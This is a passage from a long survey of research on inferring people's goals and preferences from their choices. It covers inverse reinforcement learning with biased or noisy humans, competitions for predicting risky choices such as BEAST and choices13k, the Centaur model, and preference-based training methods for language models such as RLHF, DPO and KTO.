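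These comparisons all used the same kind of neural network, which only approximates good planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that made no allowance for bias, the score for most of the biased but noise-free people rose to between 96% and 99%. The exact planner did very badly with some of the noisy people, scoring less than 9% in two cases. But for people with a systematic bias and no noise, the network's inaccuracy lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it.

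Their appendix also compares how well each method inferred the goal with how well it predicted behaviour in new mazes. These are the results for a simulated person who planned perfectly:

| Method | Share of true reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, initially close to optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

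The method that predicted behaviour most accurately did not assume that the person was close to optimal. The program could therefore adjust the planner and the reward function together until they fitted the behaviour, and the resulting reward function was almost useless for identifying the goal. The exact planner predicted few actions correctly, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it identified the goal almost perfectly.

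### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Errors can also make inference easier. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way whether or not they like going fast, so an observer learns nothing about their taste for speed. Among drivers who plan less far ahead, those who like speed start to overtake by going off the road, while the others stay in lane. In a test with four possible reward functions, watching a driver who planned three steps ahead supplied about half the information needed to identify the right one, compared with less than 1% for a driver who planned seven steps ahead.

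Noise can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who always picks their favourite of two snacks reveals which one they prefer but not by how much. A Boltzmann chooser also reveals how strong the preference is, because they pick the other snack more often when the preference is weaker. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour identifies it completely.

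This works only if the observer has the right model of the errors. In the snack example, the observer has to know β. When Chan and colleagues treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, the inferences could be worse than keeping the initial guess. But a roughly correct model was often enough. Knowing that someone was short-sighted usually gave better results than the Boltzmann rule, even when the observer misjudged how short-sighted they were.

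All these people were simulated because of a problem that affects the whole field. To check an inferred goal, researchers need to know the true one, and for real people they would have to infer that too.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that the resulting errors can be small or large. They proved that a person's behaviour can be as close as you like to the assumed model, in every situation, and still lead to a badly wrong reward function. But their proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees.

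They also found a condition that prevents this. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, for example, making the chocolate better shouldn't turn you towards vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

average squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

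where c is a constant that depends on how sharply the person's choices respond to rewards, and the error in the model is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and actual choice probabilities. A better model then guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the goal. Hong and colleagues found that small modelling errors did little damage in simulations and with data from people playing a spacecraft-landing game, although some simple navigation problems break the condition. This is compatible with the poor results that Chan and colleagues got from the Boltzmann rule, since treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy isn't a small error.

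*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives exact conditions that determine which errors a wide class of models can tolerate. It also concludes that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

A modeller can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot takes what the person did for the worst available option and infers the opposite of what they want. The same problem arises when modelling anyone who satisfices. In Caplin and colleagues' search experiment, students often didn't choose the largest sum of money because they hadn't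 looked at it. An observer who assumed they had seen every option would conclude that they didn't want more money.

### Limits on thinking as an assumption

Resource rationality suggests a more general assumption, that people make good use of limited time, memory and computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be "extremely difficult" to apply in practice, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the assumption may avoid the problem that simplicity couldn't solve, because modellers who use it interpret people as trying to achieve something, and can derive possible biases from a single principle instead of listing them all in advance. It also gives modellers a reason to put more weight on decisions that people have thought about for longer.

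The assumption rules out two of the absurd explanations of Alice, because someone who makes good use of limited thinking doesn't ignore what they want or pick the worst action every time. But it doesn't rule out the explanation that Alice wants exactly what she does, since that Alice gets everything she wants with hardly any thought. To exclude her, we also need an assumption about goals, for example that people want things like meals and not particular movements at particular corners. Resource rationality is therefore itself a useful normative assumption, but it isn't enough without others.

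The objection about evolution seems less serious. A modeller can assume that people pursue their own goals fairly efficiently without assuming that evolution chose those goals. The practical difficulty remains, because the modeller has to know which limits a person has. When Zhu and colleagues estimated how forgetful a simulated searcher was, they specified in advance how the searcher's memory worked, so the program had to estimate only how strong the forgetting was.

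### Inattention, effort and learning

Researchers in 2026 studied several more specific ways to misread behaviour. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup by guiding it across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own rationality parameter:

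P(demonstration) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ₁ might be the distance from the laptop, θ₁ how much the person cares about it, and β₁ how much attention they pay to it. Only the product β₁θ₁ affects behaviour, so inattention and indifference look the same. In this method, the robot finds the features that vary most between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than without guidance. But if someone had no view about the laptop until the robot mentioned it, the request may have created the preference that the robot then learned.

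Effort causes a similar ambiguity when a user rejects an AI assistant's proposed change to a document or program. The user may dislike the change or find it too much work to check. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models the chance of acceptance as rising with the improvement and falling with the effort of checking. In one example, a change of size d improves the work by d but takes d²/2 in effort to check, so the user is as likely to accept as to reject a change of size 2. By proposing a change of about size 3, the assistant would learn the most about how much effort deters the user, but the user would accept such a change only about 17% of the time. An assistant that tries only to get its proposals accepted therefore misses useful information. Zhu and colleagues have so far tested this only in simulations.

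People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from someone whose choices improve over time, so that their average loss compared with always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can eventually identify the best option just by assuming it is the person's latest choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the rest of the reward function.

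Suppose, for example, that someone tries three restaurants once each and then always returns to the first. Their enjoyment of the three might be 10, 9 and 2, or it might be 10, 2 and 9, and their behaviour would be the same. If the first restaurant closes, an assistant who has watched every meal still won't know which of the others to suggest. But someone who learns what they like and still chooses by the Boltzmann rule will keep going to the other restaurants now and then, and will go more often to the better one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who knows β can gradually infer the rewards from these frequencies, up to an added constant.

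### Better predictions and the right goal

Models with more realistic planners predict real people better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people take the whole future into account, but the planner in this paper looks a limited number of steps ahead, and that number varies with the situation.

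| Method | Pedestrians' actions predicted | Drivers' actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without any reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

All the figures are for episodes held out of the training data. Varying foresight improved the predictions by about ten percentage points for pedestrians and nine for drivers, which is good evidence that people don't plan as the standard method assumes. But a program that imitated people, with no reward function, predicted their actions even better. Predictive accuracy therefore can't be the only test of an inferred goal, because by that test the best explanation would be that these people had no goals.

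Kim and colleagues compared the reward functions from the standard method and their own, and found average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. The two methods largely agree, but both could be wrong in the same way, and the researchers had no independent measure of what each participant wanted. In all ten types of road situation, the inferred rewards favoured stepping forward over standing still, although participants stood still more often in six of them. Perhaps the participants wanted to cross and were waiting for a gap, or perhaps some cared more about safety than the model allowed.

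Experiments can help choose between sensible explanations like these. If Alice could order her dinner the night before, the discounting model predicts that she would choose the café, and the noise model that she would usually choose donuts. No experiment of this kind can rule out the model in which Alice always fails, because its planner can produce any order she places.

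## Models learned from large sets of choices (from 2015)

Researchers usually introduced a new theory of choice with a few problems that it explained and older theories didn't. This made it hard to know which theory to use for a new problem, as the economist Alvin Roth pointed out. Since 2015, several teams have tested many theories on the same large sets of choices, often comparing them with machine-learning models.

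### The 2015 competition

*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2017) describes the first of these tests, an open competition. The organisers began with 125 Israeli students and 30 problems based on 14 known findings, including Allais's and Ellsberg's. In each problem, students chose between two options 25 times, the first five from a description alone. After each later choice, they saw what both options had paid.

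One pair of problems was the running example with payoffs of 3 and 4 shekels. Before students saw any results, 58% of choices were for the sure 3 and 39% for the 25% chance of 3. After they saw results, the shares fell to 40% and 38%, so the common ratio effect disappeared. Feedback also made students neglect rare events. In 67% of choices they took a sure 1 over a 5% chance of 20, and in 63% they accepted a 5% chance of losing 20 to avoid a sure loss of 1. Prospect theory, with its usual weights for small probabilities, predicts the opposite in both cases.

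The organisers then collected choices on 60 randomly generated problems, published all the data, and invited teams to predict choices on 60 more. They scored each entry by the average squared gap between predicted and actual shares. For example, predicting 60% when the answer was 50% gave a squared error of 0.01 for that item.

Twenty-five teams entered. The top 12 entries were all versions of BEAST, a model that the organisers had published as a benchmark. BEAST itself had an error of 0.0098 and the winner 0.0089, while an expected utility model with random errors had 0.0183. Of the seven entries that relied on machine learning or similar statistics, four took the last four places. The ranking makes BEAST look slightly better than it is, because every team could start from it and 14 did. But nobody had seen the test problems, and the entries built on prospect theory had the same chance to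 do well.

### How BEAST works

BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". When the odds are known, a person comparing options A and B goes through these steps:

1. Estimate how much more A pays than B on average.
2. Imagine between one and three possible results for each option, and average the differences between them.
3. Add the two figures and a random error. Choose A if the total is above zero.

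EV(A) − EV(B) + S(A) − S(B) + error > 0

Here EV is the average payout and S is the average of the imagined results. The person can imagine results in four ways: by following the real odds, treating every payoff as equally likely, considering only the worst payoff, or considering only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss. Each imagined draw applies the same luck to both options, so the person compares what each would pay in similar circumstances, much as in regret theory.

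The table shows the average advantage of the safer option in the running example, in shekels, under each way of imagining results.

| Way of imagining results | Sure 3 against 80% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 against 20% chance of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real odds | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| All payoffs equally likely | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Worst payoff | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| Gain or loss only | +0.8 | +0.2 |

In the second choice, both options have the same worst payoff, so the model treats the payoffs as equally likely instead. Suppose a person imagines results using the real odds half the time and each of the three biased ways a sixth of the time. The imagined results then favour the sure 3 by 0.7 in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4 by 0.16 in the second. Adding the differences in average payout changes these advantages to 0.5 and 0.21. BEAST therefore predicts both popular choices without a utility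 curve or a probability weighting function.

With feedback, the person relies less on the biased ways and more on remembered results. The 80% gamble pays more than the sure 3 in four trials out of five, so most small samples of remembered results favour it. The same process explains why people neglect rare events, since a small sample usually leaves them out.

The organisers also tested whether BEAST's success came from its ideas or from its exact formula. When they gave a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, only the numbers describing each problem, it would have come last. When they gave it 13 quantities based on BEAST's ideas, such as how often one option beats the other, it matched BEAST's error. The ideas evidently matter more than the way BEAST combines them. The organisers admitted choosing some details of the formula to fit the first 90 problems.

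### The 2018 competition

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a second competition, with 20 entries and a wider range of problems than the first. The winning team fed BEAST's predictions and its components into a machine-learning algorithm. An entry based on BEAST without machine learning came second, and the only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth.

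After the competition, the organisers compared BEAST with older theories on choices made from descriptions alone, the kind those theories were designed for. They expressed accuracy as an equivalent number of people. A score of 15 means the model predicts the next person's choices about as well as the average choices of 15 other people would.

| Model | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 |
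| Prospect theory with noisy choice | 7.2 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 1.0 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 |

Adding noise alone raised prospect theory's score from 1.0 to 7.2. The priority heuristic predicts that everyone will make the same choice, so its lack of noise may explain much of its low score. When the organisers gave each theory's predictions to a random forest, which could correct for this, the priority heuristic's score rose to 3.7, but it still came last.

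A separate contest asked teams to predict the choices of 30 individuals, each of whom had already made choices on 25 other problems. None of the 12 entries did better than assuming each person would choose like the average person. Models that accurately predict the share of people who choose each option may therefore add little to predictions of how one individual will choose.

### Giving each theory its best form

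Even 270 problems, the total after 2018, are few for training a neural network. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues trained a network to copy BEAST's predictions on about 100,000 invented problems, then adjusted it to fit real choices. Its error on the 2015 test was 0.0053, compared with 0.0739 for a network trained only on the real choices.

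They also built a much larger data set, choices13k, by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between gambles. It covers 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people answering each. A network trained on most of these data did almost equally well with or without the head start from BEAST, so the theory had mainly been making up for a shortage of data. Theory can still help when data are plentiful. Plonsky and colleagues later reported that the 2018 winner, now called BEAST-GB, outperforms deep learning models on large data sets. The version of their paper published in 2025 adds that BEAST-GB generalises well to experiments it was not trained on.

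In 2021, Joshua Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used choices13k to compare whole families of theories. When prospect theory predicts badly, the reason may be that people don't weight probabilities, or only that Tversky and Kahneman chose the wrong formula for the weights. To separate the two, Peterson's team let neural networks find the best curves for each family:

| Family | Rule | What the network can learn |
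|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | V = Σ p·u(x) | any utility curve u |
| Prospect theory | V = Σ w(p)·u(x) | any u and any weighting curve w |
| Separate valuation | V = f(gamble) | any way of valuing a gamble by itself |
| No constraint | P(A) = f(A, B) | any way of comparing two gambles |

Each family contains the one above it as a special case, so with enough training it should fit the choices it was trained on at least as well. Accuracy also rose from the top of the table to the bottom on problems left out of the training, which are the fair test. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the older theories left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained even in their best form. The gain from the third family to the fourth also suggests that people value a gamble differently depending on the alternative, as BEAST assumes.

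An unconstrained network is accurate but hard to interpret, so Peterson's team built a simpler model with two utility curves and two weighting curves. It did nearly as well. Another network sets how much each curve is used, based on both gambles, including their best and worst payoffs and how much the payoffs vary. A single utility curve and a single weighting curve can't fit every problem. For instance, a fixed weighting curve of the usual shape predicts the common ratio effect at too many probabilities.

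The networks predicted what share of a group chose each option, so this doesn't show that any one person changes curves. If some people go by average payouts and others by worst payoffs, fitting the shares may take two curves even though each person always uses the same method.

### Noise in the online data

A model can also learn patterns specific to the people whose choices it was trained on. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on one data set and tested them on another. A network trained on the 2015 laboratory data had an error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems, but 0.0277 on choices13k. Networks trained on choices13k also did worse on the laboratory data than on choices13k, although choices13k is so much larger that it should have prepared them well.

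When one gamble was plainly better, such as one offering the same chance of a larger prize, choices were closer to an even split online than in the laboratory. Thomas and colleagues therefore suspected that the online participants chose more randomly. They took the network trained on laboratory data and assumed that some online participants guessed while the rest chose as the network predicted, but with extra random error. These assumptions reduced the network's error on choices13k from 0.0277 to 0.0153, which accounts for more than half of the gap between the data sets.

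Guessing could also make a flexible model look like a better theory. If a quarter of participants guess, an option that is better in every way gets at most 87.5% of choices, whereas under the Boltzmann rule its share should approach 100% as its advantage grows. An unconstrained network can learn this ceiling, but a theory combined with the Boltzmann rule can fit it only by distorting its curves. Some of the context effects that Peterson's team found may therefore come from inattention. Thomas and colleagues didn't rerun the whole comparison with noise added to every theory, so it isn't clear how much of the ranking would change.

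### A language model trained on experiments

These networks can handle only gambles described by a fixed list of numbers, but language models can read problems written in ordinary words. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), for example, used language models to extract BEAST's ingredients from verbal descriptions and trained a statistical model on the results.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, choice by choice, including choices13k and the 2018 competition. The resulting data set, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people and covers memory and learning as well as decisions. They then built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each response from the text before it. They kept the original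 parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. Performance was measured by average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and models psychologists designed for each task scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the response the person gave. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

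Binz and colleagues also tried tasks that were not in the training data:

| New task | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, with magic carpets in place of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Repeated choice among three options, where similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The specialised model did especially badly on the second task because it didn't transfer well from two options to three. Centaur also helped to predict people's response times, although it wasn't trained to do this.

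### Behaviour without cognition?

Critics object that Centaur imitates people's behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested it in 2025 on tasks where human limits are well known. In a memory test where people can usually repeat about seven digits, Centaur could repeat as many as 256. It therefore doesn't even reproduce the forgetting that a theory of human memory should explain.

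Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions instead. In one version, they removed the description of the task and told Centaur to always answer with the letter J. A system that understood this instruction would have done so. Centaur's predictions generally became less accurate, but they still fitted the participants' original choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding argue that Centaur relies heavily on statistical patterns in the answers and much less on understanding the task.

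In the 2015 competition, students repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before they saw any results, and 83% of the time afterwards. A program that always predicted a repeat would be right that often without any information about the options. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier responses, so it can use habits like this to predict choices.

Binz and colleagues had tried to rule out mere copying by having Centaur generate a whole series of choices, responding to its own earlier ones. In one learning task it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's moves with only 35%. Participants in the original study had also found the artificial player harder to predict. These results show that Centaur has learned to do more than repeat the last answer, but they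 don't answer the objection about memory, because a system without human limits can still produce human-looking choices in tasks that don't test those limits.

Binz and colleagues mainly defend Centaur as a tool for finding theories. They illustrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing several experts' ratings. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's opinion only to break a tie. They turned this explanation into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formal model didn't. In those cases, people often chose the product with fewer positive ratings because the most reliable expert liked it. A revised model that weighs both considerations together predicted the choices as well as Centaur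 did.

The revised model combines tallying with the idea behind take-the-best, and readers can understand and test it. Centaur helped distinguish errors that a better theory could avoid from noise that no theory could predict. But such a model can also fit a group in which some people only count ratings and others only follow the best expert.

In 2025, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Hanbo Xie and colleagues trained language models to write an explanation of people's risky choices before predicting them, and rewarded the models for accurate predictions. This reward favours explanations that lead to good predictions, whether or not they describe what people were thinking. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to copy an explicit model of ideal reasoning, then tune it on human behaviour until its predictions for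 new data stop improving. Researchers can then look at what changed during the tuning to see what the explicit model left out.

### What accuracy can decide

If expected utility predicts choices on new problems worse than its rivals do, even with the best possible utility curve, that is good evidence against it. But a ranking of models holds only for the kind of problem and the kind of prediction tested. In another large comparison, Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia (2022) tested 58 models and found that a version of prospect theory performed best.

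Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, looked for the reason. The earlier team had left out BEAST because its predictions require simulation. When Agassi and Plonsky added BEAST, it did poorly on problems with only gains, largely because of experiments designed to produce particular context effects. A more flexible version, AdaBEAST, ranked tenth on those problems and fifth on problems that mixed gains and losses. It came first on the only two data sets made up entirely of randomly selected problems. In predictions for people whose choices were not used to fit the models, the difference between AdaBEAST and the best model was no longer statistically significant.

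Prospect theory and AdaBEAST can therefore predict choices about equally well while describing different thought processes. Under prospect theory, someone takes the sure $3,000 partly because they treat an 80% chance as less than 80%. The same person may instead have imagined a few results, one of which was getting nothing, as AdaBEAST describes. More choices of the same kind may never distinguish between the two accounts.

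In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) nevertheless take the competitions as evidence about how people think. They think BEAST succeeds because people doubt the odds they are given and fall back on what worked in similar situations. They ask what can be learned from understanding a theory that predicts badly. That is a fair challenge to prospect theory, but the competitions didn't measure whether people doubted the odds. A more direct test would let some participants check the odds, perhaps by counting the tickets before the draw. If doubt is the cause, those participants should choose the sure $3,000 less often.

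Most of these comparisons also used small gambles with stated payoffs, so they provide little evidence about theories of plans and reasons. A model could predict people's choices in all 13,006 choices13k problems and still be unable to represent Colin's promise to ignore his book when choosing his son's school.

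## Human judgements in the training of language models (from 2017)

Chatbot developers also need to find out what people want, but they can ask people to judge the chatbot's answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed this method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train programs to do things that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define in code, such as a robot's backflip. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which was better. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the program learned to behave in ways that scored well. The robot learned to backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

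Developers of language models use the same method in three steps:

1. Raters read a prompt and two answers from the language model, and choose the better answer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

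The second step uses the Boltzmann rule for pairs, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers usually fix β at 1. If τ is the strength of the penalty in the third step, the ideal result is a language model that gives each answer with probability

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/τ)

where P₀ is the probability before this training. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative from 2023, combines the two formulas and trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

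The first formula assumes that each answer has a single worth, which is the same for every rater and doesn't depend on the answer beside it, and that raters make only random errors. It leaves out decoys, preferences that raters form on the spot, and incommensurable answers. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they couldn't compare two clips, but discarded those pairs. They did allow for carelessness by assuming that 10% of choices were pure guesses, so the predicted majority is at most 95%, however large the gap in scores.

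### When raters want different things

Suppose that 60% of people gain 1 from answer A compared with answer B, and 40% lose 3. Average utility favours B:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

If people choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.41 higher than B. If the language model gave the two answers equally often before the third step and τ is 0.1, it will give A 98% of the time afterwards.

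*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns from their feedback to mention the grants less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who can't afford college without a grant.

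The reward model can't allow for income because it receives only the prompt and the answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each wins against the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking follows because the fitted scores make each answer's predicted average share match its actual one, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted share.

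Under this rule, the ranking of A and B can depend on a third answer. Suppose C is a poor imitation of B. The 60% rank A first, B second and C third, and the 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model now ranks B first, although a majority still prefers A to B. C has the effect of a decoy even though no individual rater was swayed by one. Here the change happens to help the people with more at stake, but if C had been a poor imitation of A, it would have increased A's lead. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first again.

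The original failure with two answers depends on raters making few mistakes. If they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, those who gain 1 from A choose it 73% of the time, while those who lose 3 choose B 95% of the time. A then wins only 46% of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks B higher. At β = 2, A wins 53% and the failure returns. Noise helps for the reason Chan and colleagues gave, which is that the error rate shows how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if the hidden variation is independent across answers and has the same well-behaved distribution for each. Without such conditions, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has.

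Asking for ratings would supply the missing information about how strongly people prefer A or B. If 60% of people rated A one point above B and 40% rated it three points below, the average would be −0.6 and B would win. But averaging makes sense only if a point means the same to every rater, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no common unit between people. A rater who wanted more influence could also write −30 instead of −3.

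Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, to show where hidden context matters. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without giving the reward model the criterion used in each comparison. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

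| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging answers by the low end of the range nearly halved the preference for harmful answers, with a small loss of helpfulness. This caution suits harmful content, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. It would work poorly for questions of taste, because a few people who dislike an answer could keep it from everyone else.

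### A training objective based on prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, tried to improve the theory of the rater by borrowing from prospect theory. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, which is cheaper to collect than comparisons. The language model learns to maximise this value:

v = σ(s(r − z)) for an answer labelled good

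v = σ(s(z − r)) for an answer labelled bad

Here r is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and z is a reference point, an estimate of the average of r over the language model's own answers. The number s sets how quickly the value levels off, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. With s at its usual 0.1, a good answer has a value of 0.50 at the reference point. Raising r by 10 increases the value to 0.73, and raising it by another 10 to 0.88, so each further increase in r adds less.

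The method keeps the reference point and the diminishing effect of additional gains and losses. It drops probability weighting, since people never see the probabilities of a language model's possible answers. It also drops Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, which makes training unstable. Loss aversion is optional, and by default good and bad answers have equal weight.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that the method matched or beat direct preference optimisation on language models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They also changed parts of the method and tested one language model on mathematics problems and on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks:

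| Training method | Mathematics problems | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| Kahneman-Tversky optimisation | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Same, without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| Same, with a straight line for the value curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Same, with bad answers weighted twice as much | 47.0% | 30.5% |

The reference point and the curve helped, but loss aversion did not. Weighting bad answers twice as heavily as good ones, a ratio close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25, made the results much worse.

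These results are good evidence that the method works but only weak evidence about raters, because the feedback in this test was synthetic and didn't directly involve human psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the method may succeed for another reason, because the curve flattens at both ends. Answers whose labels clash badly with what the language model has learned then have little effect on training, and many of those labels are probably mistakes. The researchers also admit that people's feelings about money are "almost certainly different" from how they judge text. The method doesn't solve the problem of the 60% and the 40% either, because its default settings favour whatever the majority prefers.

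### Giving less weight to biased judgements

Prospect theory describes how people value things, but some of what it describes may be error. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to stop language models from learning raters' errors. They give each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

A second language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The numbers θ and k set where β starts to fall and how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps nearly full weight.

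Suppose a bias sways three raters but not a fourth. While the two answers still have equal scores, each comparison changes the scores in proportion to its β. The three biased choices have a combined weight of 0.15 and the unbiased one has a weight of 0.95, so the answer the fourth rater chose gets the higher score. Using the same lower β for all four raters wouldn't help, because the biased choices would still outweigh the unbiased one by three to one.

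Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy from the Linda problem. The CogBias dataset has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, of which they used 29. For each question, they paired the best answer with a biased one and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

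On CogBias, the language model chose the best answer 42.4% of the time before this training and 67.6% afterwards. Training on the same labels with a fixed β brought this below 2%. On BRU, the model chose the best answer 49.2% of the time with the new method and about 10% with a fixed β, but the test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the original language model wasn't statistically significant.

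The new method's advantage over the fixed β came mostly from the judge. The advantage was over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases where the judge was systematically wrong, and had reversed its verdicts there.

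The main limitation is that no human raters took part. The researchers simulated the biased labels, and every question had an answer they counted as best. Real raters' errors are less regular, and a judge may mistake some of their sound choices for biased ones.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a bias. The Linda problem is a clear case because the common answer breaks a rule of logic. But suppose a user asks whether to take $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000, and a rater prefers the answer that recommends the sure sum. A judge with a list of known biases might conclude that the rater overvalues certainty and discount the choice. If the rater would really hate to end up with nothing, the judge has discounted a real preference and made the language model more likely to recommend gambling.

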